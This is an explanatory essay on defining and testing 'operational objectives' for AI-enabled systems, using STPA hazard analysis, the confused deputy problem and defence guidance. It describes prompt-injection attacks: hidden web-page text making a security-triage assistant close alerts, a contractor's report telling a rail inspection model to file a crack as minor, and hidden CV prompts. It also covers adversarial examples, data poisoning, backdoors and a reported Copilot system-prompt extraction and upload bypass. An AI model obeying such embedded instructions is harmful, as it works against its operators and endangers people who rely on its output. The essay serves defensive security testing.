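# Operational Objectives in AI Security: Finding, Stating, Testing and Reporting What a System Must Preserve Under Attack

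## What an operational objective is

In AI security, an operational objective is an outcome or limit that a system must preserve even when someone is trying to make it fail. For example, large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that watches the organisation's computers for signs of intrusion, and the team may use a language model as an assistant to take the first look at incoming alerts. The assistant summarises each alert, looks up suspicious web addresses, recommends a severity level and drafts notes for the human analysts. An intruder could register a web domain and put up a page that looks like a software-update notice but includes an instruction, perhaps in hidden text, for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. If the assistant fetches the page during its checks and follows the instruction, it marks a serious incident as harmless and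 no analyst opens it. The centre then misses an intrusion that its own detection software picked up, even though the intruder has stolen no password, broken into no server and altered no database.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) use this scenario in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* to argue that security testers need a wider idea of what counts as a successful attack. The scenario is hypothetical, but its main assumption is realistic, since alert data routinely contains text that an attacker chose, such as filenames, web addresses, email headers and command arguments. A tester who looks only for stolen credentials and breached servers would pass the assistant. To fail it, the tester needs an operational objective, which is a statement of what the assistant was supposed to keep true. In this case, the objective is that no high-severity incident is downgraded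 or closed without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

### The parts of the definition

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define an operational objective as a "mission-level outcome or constraint" that an AI-enabled system must preserve both in normal use and under attack. They call a system AI-enabled if a learned model materially influences behaviour that affects operational outcomes. A hospital that runs a model offline to study last year's admissions probably does not have an AI-enabled system in this sense.

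A "mission-level" objective is stated in terms of the mission, which is whatever the organisation deployed the system to do. Keeping unauthorised people from getting through a door is an objective at this level, whereas labelling 98% of images correctly or keeping a server running describes how a component performs. The distinction matters because the same model error can be harmless in one system, where a later check catches it, and disastrous in another.

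An outcome is something that should happen, such as ranking incidents correctly. The organisation may state it as a threshold, for example that accuracy must stay above a certain level even when an attacker supplies some of the input. A constraint is something that must not happen, whatever else the system achieves. In the paper's example, the system must never carry out a destructive action without human authorisation. One clear case is enough to show that an absolute constraint has been broken, but testing a threshold on a rate takes many cases.

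The verb "preserve" suggests that the system meets the objective to begin with. If the assistant downgrades serious incidents even when no one is attacking it, an attacker can do little further harm to the objective, and the organisation already has a quality problem before security comes into it. The test that Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe therefore starts with a baseline run, the same test case without the attack. The verb also covers omissions. An assistant that leaves important evidence out of its summary has failed to preserve the objective, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

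The last part, "normal and adversarial conditions", holds the system to the same standard whether or not it is under attack. "Adversarial conditions" cannot include every conceivable attack, because no system can meet its objectives once an attacker controls all of it. The definition therefore depends on the organisation separately stating which attacker it has in mind.

Objectives vary with the system. A face-recognition door must admit only authorised people. An incident-triage assistant must make sure analysts see serious alerts. A clinical decision-support system, which suggests diagnoses or treatments to a doctor, must keep its advice clinically appropriate even when someone has tampered with the material it reads. An invented example with no technical history is also useful. Suppose a rail operator has an inspection assistant that reads track images and contractors' written reports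 and ranks defects for repair. Its objective might be never to rank a safety-critical defect below one that can wait.

### Resources, behaviour and objectives

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe three layers, with objectives at the top. The bottom layer is implementation resources, meaning anything the system is built from or runs on. In the invented rail system, these include the cameras, the servers, the contractors' upload page, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the prompts that describe the model's task. The middle layer is AI-governed behaviour, which is what the system does as a result of a learned model. In the rail system, this includes the label it gives an image, its summary of a report and the order of the repair list. The objective about safety-critical defects belongs to the top layer. The resources produce the behaviour, which determines whether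 the system meets the objective.

In conventional software, programmers write the rules that connect the bottom layer to the top. An attacker who wants different behaviour usually has to change something underneath, for example by taking over an account or editing a database record. A learned model's response to an input depends on its training and the whole surrounding context, and no programmer has specified it case by case. So an attacker can sometimes change the middle layer just by supplying an input through a channel that the operator left open on purpose.

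This contrast is easy to overstate. Ordinary web applications have long suffered from injection attacks, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, and those attackers also start with only an open input field. But that weakness is a programming error with a known remedy, which is to pass the text to the database strictly as data. Language models have no equally dependable remedy. Resources also still matter. Someone who steals credentials or alters model weights can do great damage to a system's behaviour, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect this to remain the most important route of attack in many systems.

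The middle layer includes the model's raw output, what the rest of the system does with that output, and the effect on people who rely on it. The security assistant in the scenario cannot take destructive actions without human approval, but it ranks incidents, suppresses duplicates and recommends closure, so it controls much of what an analyst sees. Allahbakhsh and colleagues compare an AI agent in this position to the "confused deputy", a problem Hardy described in 1988, in which an outsider who needs no privileges of their own tricks a program into misusing its legitimate ones.

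### What counts as penetration

A penetration test is an authorised attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives seven definitions of *penetration testing*. In the most detailed one, evaluators mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. They often use real attackers' tools, and they mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. A typical finding is a chain of steps that gives the tester something they should not have, such as an administrator's privileges or a restricted file.

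Allahbakhsh and colleagues keep this discipline but change the test of success. They define penetration as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates at least one operational objective under an explicit threat model. Breaking into a server is still one way to do this. The definition excludes errors that no attacker induced, such as a chatbot inventing a fact unprompted. An attacker who gets the assistant to write an odd sentence that alters no decision has shown only behavioural susceptibility, which is influence without a demonstrated violation.

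A violation occurs when the behaviour causes, enables or "materially contributes to" the failure of an objective. The last phrase covers systems that advise people. If an analyst closes a serious incident after reading a misleading summary, the analyst made the decision, but the summary contributed to it. The paper does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material, so two testers could reasonably disagree about the same case.

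The opening scenario may not need a new definition. The assistant is part of the organisation's defences, so an intruder who silences it has arguably bypassed a security feature, which the wording that NIST collects would already cover. The argument for widening the definition seems stronger for the clinical and rail systems. People would not ordinarily call a ranked list of track defects a security feature, but an attacker who reorders it may cause a derailment.

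An operational objective depends on a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they cannot do. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, describe a threat as an adverse action by an agent on an asset, and suggest describing the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. For attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, adds what the attacker knows about the model and at what stage of its life the attack takes place. In the security-assistant scenario, the attacker is an outsider who has no login, cannot see the assistant's standing instructions, and cannot change the model weights or the centre's response procedures. They can put text into web pages, log entries, email headers and ticket comments that the assistant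 may later process.

Whether an act counts as penetration depends on the threat model. Suppose a tester changes the ranking of defects by altering the model weights. The finding is valid if the threat model assumes an attacker who has broken into the operator's model storage, but not if it assumes one who can only submit reports and pictures, as a contractor can.

### Three ways to change what a model does

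The attacks that matter most here come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems. Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably makes the model follow one part and treat another only as information. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, as on the intruder's web page. In the rail example, a contractor who wants to hide poor work could add a sentence to a written report telling any automated reader to list the defect as already repaired. Developers have tried to separate instructions from other text, for instance by training models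 to give some sources of instruction priority over others. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that this separation is possible in principle, but judge it fragile in current systems and hard to validate across a multi-step workflow.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects those scores, then adjust thousands of pixels slightly to favour the wrong label. Each change may be too small to see, but their effects on the score add up. An attacker without a copy can sometimes use a similar model to make an image that the target also misclassifies. Attackers can also alter physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems classified as speed-limit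 signs, and people in glasses whom recognition systems misidentified. Someone attacking the rail assistant might paint a pattern beside a crack so that the model labels the crack a shadow.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns to respond wrongly. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which its owner is likely to notice. A more careful attacker leaves general performance alone and corrupts the response to a few chosen inputs, or plants a backdoor, a wrong response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a contractor supplied labelled pictures to train the rail assistant and marked one type of crack as harmless, the finished model could score well on an ordinary accuracy test and still miss that type of crack in service. "Poisoning" can also mean planting documents in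 a collection that a finished system searches when it answers. This leaves the training untouched and is more like indirect prompt injection.

### How settled the idea is

The term "operational objective", in this sense, is new, and no standards body has adopted the 2026 definition. It comes from a conceptual preprint by three authors at Ferdowsi University of Mashhad and the Brussels company Sensifai. They offer definitions, a testing workflow and the worked scenario, but they ran no experiment. There is therefore no attack success rate, and it is unknown whether testers who start from objectives find more problems, or worse ones, than testers who do not. The paper lists specifying objectives first among its open research problems because objectives depend on context and partly on values. This gap is serious because the objective determines what counts as penetration. An organisation can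 pass almost any test if it writes its objective narrowly enough. Testers also cannot check an objective as vague as "the assistant should be trustworthy".

Operational objectives resemble some older and better-established ideas. One is mission assurance, which the US Department of Defense (DoD) defines in *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016) as a process for protecting "the continued function and resilience of capabilities and assets" that essential missions rely on. A March 2026 instruction from the U.S. Air Force (2026) still uses that wording, applied to assets that the department has designated as critical. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, Volume 2 of NIST's Special Publication 800-160, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) adopted the DoD definition and built on it an account of cyber resiliency, the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adversity.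 They assume that the adversary will get in and stay, and ask how essential functions can carry on in a degraded state. This puts the mission first, much as operational objectives do, but the adversary they chiefly plan for has a foothold inside the system, whereas an attacker who plants a web page has none. The closest term is "security objectives" in the Common Criteria. These are statements of an intent to counter identified threats or satisfy an organisation's policies and assumptions, for example that a product shall authenticate all users before giving them access to a service. Evaluators check the objectives that the product must meet and assume that its surroundings meet the rest. The current edition of the matching international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the clause on security objectives. However, a security objective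 responds to a threat that someone has already listed, whereas Allahbakhsh and colleagues have the tester write the operational objective first and then look for attackers who could defeat it. How an organisation should arrive at its list of threats is outside the scope of the Common Criteria.

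## Finding a system's objectives by working back from losses

An organisation that buys an AI system usually gets a description of its functions and perhaps an accuracy figure, but no list of operational objectives. Allahbakhsh and colleagues offer finished examples of objectives rather than a method for finding them. Safety engineers already have a suitable method. They start with the outcomes that people will not accept and work back to what the system must do to prevent them. Adapted to AI security, the procedure has four steps:

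1. List the people whom the system affects and the losses they will not accept.
2. Name the system states that could lead to each loss.
3. Invert each state into a constraint, a condition that keeps the system out of that state.
4. Mark the constraints that depend on AI-governed behaviour. These are the candidates for operational objectives.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The first three steps come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, start from the observation that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because the components interact badly. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated them as a sign of landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the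 surface. Engineers expected this sensor noise, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Learned models can cause the same kind of accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

In STPA, a loss involves something that stakeholders value. It may be a death, an injury, a leak of sensitive information or the failure of a mission. Zhou and Chen (2025) use this broad definition in *E-LENS* to treat unfairness as a loss, and apply STPA to a system that shortlists job applicants.

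A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers control only part of what produces a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant, for instance, cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest town, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

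Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must stay at least that far apart. A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. In this example, someone or something must detect that the aircraft are too close and keep them from colliding.

Leveson and Thomas give rules for wording these statements. A hazard should not name a component, since an analyst who writes "brake failure" has already settled on one cause and may overlook the rest. It should not contain the word "unsafe", which is what the hazard is meant to define. A constraint should not name a solution. They also advise listing only about seven to ten hazards and noting which losses each could lead to, so that a reviewer can trace every later requirement back to something people care about.

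Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the technique to deliberate attacks and called the result STPA-Sec. They intend it for a team of security, operations and domain experts, who focus on the system structure that let a threat cause a loss rather than on the threat itself. The early steps are the same as for safety. The team considers attackers at the end, when it asks why the system might do something harmful and includes deliberate interference among the possible reasons. This order suits operational objectives, because a derailment is equally unacceptable whether a dirty lens or a dishonest contractor hid the crack. The team still needs a threat model, because the losses determine what the system must preserve but not which attackers it must withstand.

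### The rail example

In the invented rail example, the people affected include passengers, train crews, track workers, the engineers who schedule repairs, the contractors who inspect the track and the operator's managers. Passengers are easy to leave out because they never use the inspection assistant and nobody invites them to the meetings. The list of losses then fills up with users' complaints, such as slow reports and awkward screens. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) deliberately looks for people whom a system affects indirectly. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, it identifies 20 kinds of stakeholder, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails.

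A first pass for the railway might produce these entries:

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint | Role of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A derailment kills or injures people | A train runs over a critical defect that nobody scheduled for repair | No train runs over a critical defect unless someone has scheduled its repair | Labels, summarises and ranks defects, and drafts the shift report |
| A train hits a track worker | A train enters a section where people are working | Trains stay out of sections where people are working | None |
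| Passengers lose their service | The operator closes a line that has no critical defect | The operator closes a line only for a defect that justifies it | May rank a harmless mark as critical |

Many trains might cross a cracked rail safely before a heavy one breaks it on a freezing night. The crack is still part of a hazard because it can, in the worst case, cause a derailment. The operator cannot control the weather, but it can make sure that every critical defect is scheduled for repair.

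The constraint that protects track workers is vital to the railway, but the AI test leaves it out because the assistant has no part in it. The test includes the constraint on critical defects because the engineers schedule repairs from the assistant's ranked list and the shift report it drafts. The assistant does not run trains or mend track, so it cannot satisfy that constraint alone, and the analyst has to work out its share. STPA has a step for this, in which engineers assign responsibilities to each part of the system so that the parts together enforce the constraint. Here the engineers must schedule the repair, and the assistant must keep every critical defect where the engineers will see it and act on it.

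Suppose the repair list has a band for same-day repair, and the engineers read the shift report when they start work. The objective is then that no critical defect drops below same-day repair, or out of the shift report, without an engineer's sign-off. Before anyone can test this, the operator still has to define "critical" and "sign-off".

An analyst who looked only at model accuracy would not have found this objective. If the assistant ranks 2,000 defects a month and gets 99.5% of them right, it makes ten errors. Those could be ten harmless marks ranked too high or ten critical cracks ranked too low, and the accuracy would be the same. An attacker would try to get critical cracks ranked too low.

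### The authority boundary

The authority boundary separates what the AI decides by itself from what a person decides. The system's permissions alone may not show where this boundary is, because an AI with few permissions, like the security assistant, can still decide a great deal through what it shows people.

So the analyst has to ask what the AI can do, recommend, suppress and omit, and then what people will accept from it unchecked. In the rail example, the assistant can reorder the repair list by itself. It also recommends repair dates, suppresses reports that appear to duplicate earlier ones, and omits from the shift report any defect it classifies as minor. The engineers compare the top of the list with the photographs, but they have no time to open the items marked as duplicates or minor. The assistant's ranking is therefore only advice at the top of the list but final at the bottom,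 although nobody decided to give the assistant that authority.

A diagram of the approval process can hide this. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure, their diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back, "does not assume obedience". A box marked "engineer approves" means only that the engineer has a way to object, not that the engineer will look or will see enough to know that something is wrong.

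Copying the vendor's feature list is a tempting shortcut at this point. The list might read "detects defects, summarises reports, ranks repairs", and it would lead to objectives such as "rank defects accurately". No vendor advertises that its product leaves things out, so an objective about omission is unlikely to come from the features. STPA brings such objectives out with a checklist. For every action that a person or program can take to control something, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the action

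- does not happen;
- happens when it should not;
- happens too early, too late or in the wrong order; or
- stops too soon or goes on too long.

The assistant can mishandle the same-day band in several ways. If it never puts a critical crack there, it violates the objective above. If it puts dozens of trivial marks there, the crews may run out of time before they reach the crack. If it adds the crack after the engineers have read the shift report, nobody acts until the next shift. If it removes the crack as soon as a contractor's report describes the repair as finished, trains may run over an unrepaired crack.

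That last case leads to a second objective, that no critical defect leaves the list until an engineer has confirmed the repair. A dishonest contractor would probably attack this objective first, since a single false sentence in a report might be enough to get a defect removed. A list of functions would not have suggested the objective, because removing finished jobs looks like tidying up.

Researchers have begun to apply the same analysis to AI agents, which call software tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify an agent's hazards, then enforcing the resulting constraints with information flow control, which restricts where data may go. Agents need such constraints because they often add a tool's output to the text they work from, so one bad result can affect all their later reasoning.

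### What US defence guidance asks for, and when

Two US defence documents from 2025 put this work at the start of a project. In its guide to tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI, DoD (2025) says mission and system owners "need to establish security objectives as early as possible". Data, acquisition and cybersecurity staff help by identifying what the mission needs and how the developers will build the system. Owners then set the level of protection according to the system's function, the information it handles and the impact on the mission if something goes wrong. DoD recommends that they review these levels at least at each re-authorisation. The guide does not set new policy, and parts of the department may meet the underlying requirements in their own way.

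That guide uses the traditional objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that information stays secret, correct and accessible. These do not lead directly to the rail objective. If a contractor uses their own account to submit a report containing a hidden instruction, nobody has broken in or altered a stored record, and people could argue about whether integrity has failed. The guide also leaves expectations about an AI system's performance to other documents.

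DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closer to working back from losses. It calls for government test teams to join from the beginning of development, establish the mission context, identify potential hazards and relate measures of model performance to measures of mission performance. The teams should assess worst-case performance separately from average performance, because small changes in input can produce sharply different output and errors do not follow a predictable pattern. They should also check that requirements can be tested in principle and that the tests are feasible and affordable. DoD adds that the use of AI is a design choice and should not be a requirement. In the rail example, "use image recognition to rank defects" would therefore be a poor requirement. "Keep critical defects in front of an engineer"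 would be better because it would still make sense if the operator replaced the assistant with a spreadsheet.

### Who decides when people disagree

Requiring "same-day repair" involves a value judgement, because it allows trains to run for several hours over a defect the operator knows is critical. A passenger might want the line closed at once. A manager who answers for cancelled trains might prefer to allow two days, and the engineers might object to signing off every change on a busy shift. Better data on how fast cracks grow would help estimate the risk of each policy, but it could not determine how much risk passengers should bear so that trains run on time.

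Leveson and Thomas call the stakeholders "the ultimate decision makers" on which losses to consider, and say that management, government regulations or customers may define those losses. Stakeholders can also rank the losses, and the ranking then applies to the hazards and constraints too, because each of them traces back to a loss. If the stakeholders disagree on the ranking, somebody needs the authority to choose.

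*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a reference guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns most of that responsibility to the organisation's leadership, with input from all levels. It also recommends gathering requirements from a diverse set of stakeholders, then identifying and resolving the tensions between them. DoD lets each of its organisations set its own tolerance for risk, within department policy. System owners document any departure from the standard set of security controls in the system's security plan, so that the authorising official can consider it when deciding whether the system may operate.

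For the railway, a senior manager who answers for track safety is the natural person to decide, within limits that the regulator sets. That manager should consult the engineers, the contractors and someone who can speak for passengers. The vendor should not decide, because it has an interest in objectives that its product already meets. The tester can point out that an objective is vague or impossible to test, but has no particular standing to say how to trade delay against risk.

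The record of the decision should give the objective and the loss behind it, the alternatives the manager rejected, any objections, the name of the person who decided and a date for review. Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to document their assumptions and any losses they exclude. Suppose the operator excludes the harm to a contractor who loses work because the assistant wrongly reports a defect. If that exclusion is in writing, a later tester can see that it was deliberate and the contractor has a specific decision to challenge, though the exclusion may still be unfair.

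### What the analysis costs

Leveson and Thomas describe a team of eight who applied STPA to a new automated manufacturing process in a large organisation. The facilitator was a master's student with training in STPA, and the other seven had never used it. The full analysis took three weeks and about 300 person-hours. The team identified the losses and hazards in its first group meeting, which also covered an introduction to the method and a first sketch of the control structure. The meeting lasted less than three hours, or fewer than 24 person-hours, which many organisations could spare even if they did not complete the analysis.

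It is less clear whether STPA takes less time and fewer resources than the alternatives. Leveson and Thomas pass on reports that it takes two or three orders of magnitude less of both than older methods, but acknowledge that they have little carefully collected data. If those reports were literally true, the manufacturing analysis would have taken at least 30,000 hours by an older method, which is hard to believe. Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and see this as a reason developers outside fields such as aviation seldom use it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) likewise treats "the method's cost, not its value" as what holds it back.

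Language models can do some of the listing. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, on their trail recommender. From the 20 kinds of stakeholder they got 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and they merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would not have anticipated some of the results, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. But this was one worked example in a position paper, and people still had to judge which items were relevant and important. Generating candidates with a model gives experts more to sort through, and even 50 hazards is several times the number that Leveson and Thomas consider manageable.

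Using AI tools to help with hazard analysis also gives an attacker another way to attack the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to these tools, and one of the hazards it finds is a tampered system description that steers the result. Someone who could edit the rail system's description might keep a hazard off the list, and then nobody would write an objective to prevent it.

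## Telling objectives apart from the resources that serve them

A first list of objectives usually includes some statements about the system's parts, such as "the model weights stay secret". These may be good security requirements, but a tester who treats them as operational objectives can pass a system that has failed at its job. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that objectives are "not identical to the resources used to implement the system".

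### The replacement test

A statement is an objective if someone would still need it after the operator replaced a component with another that did the same job. Otherwise, it protects a resource.

The imagined replacement should work in a different way from the original. If the rail operator swapped one neural network for another, the new one would have weights too, and keeping weights secret would look like a permanent need. If engineers with a paper checklist took over, there would be no weights to protect. Here is the test applied to six statements from the invented railway:

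| Statement | If engineers did the job on paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights stay secret | There are no weights | Protects a resource |
| Only two administrators can edit the assistant's prompt | There is no prompt | Protects a resource |
| The image server runs 99.9% of the time | There is no image server | Protects a resource |
| The shift report leaves out no critical defect | Whoever writes the report must still include them all | Objective |
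| No critical defect leaves the list until an engineer has confirmed the repair | A paper list needs the same rule | Objective |
| Nobody outside the safety team learns who made a confidential report | Letters in a filing cabinet need the same protection | Objective |

The last statement is the hard case because, like the one about weights, it is about secrecy. Suppose the railway lets staff report a colleague's bad work in confidence, and the assistant reads those reports too. If names leak, people will stop reporting, so keeping them secret is part of the scheme's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that extract training data from generative models. If the developers trained the assistant on the confidential reports, someone who stole the weights might be able to recover names. Keeping the weights secret would then matter a great deal, but still only as a means of protecting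 the names, and the operator could protect them better by removing them before training.

The answer also depends on whose mission it is. For the company that built the model, keeping the weights away from competitors may be close to an objective, since the business could depend on it.

A statement that fails the test should stay in the security plan, with a note of the objective it serves. Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for an attacker to calculate which pixels to change so that the model misses a crack, which helps keep critical defects in the shift report. But a contractor can put a misleading sentence in a report without seeing the weights.

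Some statements that pass, such as "the railway is safe", are still too vague to use.

### When resources and objectives come apart

Resources are intact if no attacker has gained access or control beyond what the operator gave them. They are compromised if one has. Either condition can go with a kept or a violated objective:

| | Objective kept | Objective violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources intact** | The assistant ranks a critical crack for same-day repair | A contractor's report text moves the crack into the minor band |
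| **Resources compromised** | An intruder controls the ranking server, but a separate rule holds the crack in place and pages an engineer | An intruder deletes the crack from the repair database and nobody notices |

A contractor has made a poor weld, and a crack has opened beside it. The contractor logs in with their own account and uploads a photograph and a written report, as the job requires. The report ends with a note to automated systems, claiming that the mark duplicates an earlier entry that an engineer has closed and instructing them to file it as minor. The assistant follows the note, moves the crack into the minor band and leaves it out of the shift report. No engineer opens the entry, so nobody schedules a repair. Every server has run the software its owner installed, and the logs show an authorised user submitting a permitted type of file.

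Similar attacks exist outside the example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, intended to make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count does not show how often these attempts changed an assistant's recommendations, but it does show that ordinary businesses already see a benefit in influencing a ranking.

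In the opposite case, an intruder steals an administrator's password, takes over the ranking server and tries to move the crack into the minor band. A different machine publishes the repair list, applying a fixed rule to crack measurements that come directly from the inspection equipment. Under this rule, any crack above a certain length stays in the same-day band until an engineer agrees to move it. The machine blocks the change and pages the engineer on duty, who refuses it. The objective has held, but the operator must still deal with a serious break-in, especially since the intruder may find the second machine next. If the machine had paged the engineer without blocking the change, the tester would have had to record a violation, because the crack would have left the same-day band without an engineer's approval.

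Testers should still consider ordinary break-ins, even though the contractor's attack is more novel. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers who already have access to a network often find it more practical to attack the AI part of a system directly than to use the mathematical attacks in the academic literature. They also describe attackers moving from goals such as gaining privileges to manipulating an AI system's output, for instance by flooding it with false positives. An intruder with those aims would compromise the railway's resources to violate its objective.

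### The confused deputy

The contractor has no authority over the repair list but changes it through the assistant, which does. This makes the assistant a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* explains the problem with "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write its debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also collected usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

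Hardy points out that the code for writing the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

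The inspection assistant also has two sources of authority. The operator lets it order the list, and contractors give it reports to read. When it lowers a rank because of an instruction in a report, it uses the operator's authority for the contractor's purpose. Hardy's solution is hard to apply here because a language model does not reliably keep the two sources apart. David C calls such models "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant reading a contractor's report could add a defect to the list but not lower a defect's rank. The drawback is that an engineer would have to check every honest report that a mark is harmless.

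Tymshare's file permissions already showed that the customer should not be able to change the billing records. Many organisations have no permissions for things like a defect's rank, so unless the railway has written down an objective, the contractor's sentence may not break any rule.

### What the attacker wants

In security taxonomies, "objective" also refers to the attacker's aims. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, including goal hijacking, data privacy violations, model theft, availability abuse and surveillance. Below these are 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques.

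An attacker objective describes what an adversary might want from AI systems in general, whereas an operational objective describes what must stay true of one system. In Cisco's taxonomy, the contractor's attack is indirect prompt injection, a technique for goal hijacking. Testers can use that label to find similar attacks and known defences. But the attack would have the same label if the hidden text had only made the assistant praise the contractor's workmanship, which would not endanger any trains.

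Operational objectives and attacker objectives do not match up one to one. Attackers could keep a critical defect out of the report by hijacking the assistant's goal, poisoning its training data, spoofing a sensor or flooding the list with trivial marks, and Cisco's taxonomy assigns each method a different attacker objective. Conversely, someone could steal the model, which is itself an attacker objective, without affecting any repairs.

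The taxonomy also covers motives unevenly. "Jailbreak" is both an objective and the only technique listed under it, and the contractor's motive, to be paid for a bad weld, is not among the 19 objectives. Chang and colleagues advise organisations to choose which attacker objectives to test according to their business priorities, risk appetite and industry, so an organisation needs to know what it is protecting before it chooses. The list therefore seems most useful once an organisation has stated its operational objectives. A tester can then go through the 19 and ask how an attacker with each aim might break one of the operational objectives.

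### Whether this is only integrity

A security engineer might object that operational objectives are just integrity under a new name. Integrity can cover how a system works as well as the information it stores, so an attack that alters no record may still violate integrity.

Vassilev and colleagues organise attacks on machine learning largely by the traditional properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They list attacks on confidentiality under "privacy", and for generative AI they add misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. They define an integrity violation as interference that forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. The contractor's sentence fits this definition exactly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also defines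 AI security by the three properties, and it counts an AI's behaviour and critical functions among the assets to protect. If behaviour is an asset, lowering the crack's rank damages an asset's integrity, and the new term seems to add nothing.

A tester cannot determine from integrity alone which changed outputs matter. The NIST taxonomy's definition of integrity depends on the system's "intended objectives", which someone still has to supply. Suppose one hidden sentence makes the assistant describe a contractor's work as excellent and another makes it omit a critical crack. Both changes suit the contractor, but only the omission could lead to a derailment. Not all operational objectives fall under integrity, either, since the one about confidential reports concerns confidentiality.

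The difference affects how people grade findings. Many bug bounty programmes use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* explains that the CVSS base score combines a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability with how easy the flaw is to exploit. Intigriti, which runs such programmes, thinks this approach still works when an attack reaches a system's data or tools, but needs adapting for AI agents that produce harmful output "while remaining technically secure".

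However, a good security engineer would go further than the word "integrity" and might write that text submitted by a contractor must not lower a defect's rank without an engineer's sign-off. This requirement specifies which change matters, and a test based on it would catch the contractor's attack. The test would miss a contractor who painted a pattern beside the crack to fool the image model, because the requirement covers only text. The engineer could fix this by writing the operational objective, which is that nothing may lower a critical defect's rank without a sign-off.

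The objection is largely right. Operational objectives do not add a new security property, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that NIST's guidance on cyber resiliency already supports thinking at this level. Using them does oblige a team to write the requirement in terms of the mission before testing, and to judge the test by that requirement. A team that already does this gains little from the new term.

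### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Vendors and researchers disagree about how to treat a prompt injection that changes a model's behaviour without giving anyone access to data or functions they are not entitled to. Cybersecurity engineer John Russell reported four issues in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to the security blog HackingPassion, he used prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt (its standing instructions), got around a restriction on file uploads by encoding the file as text, and ran commands inside the sandbox meant to isolate them. Microsoft closed the cases, stating that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The security company TecnetOne reports that Microsoft was applying its official criteria, and describes the dispute as being about whether such behaviour is a threat or a known limitation of language models.

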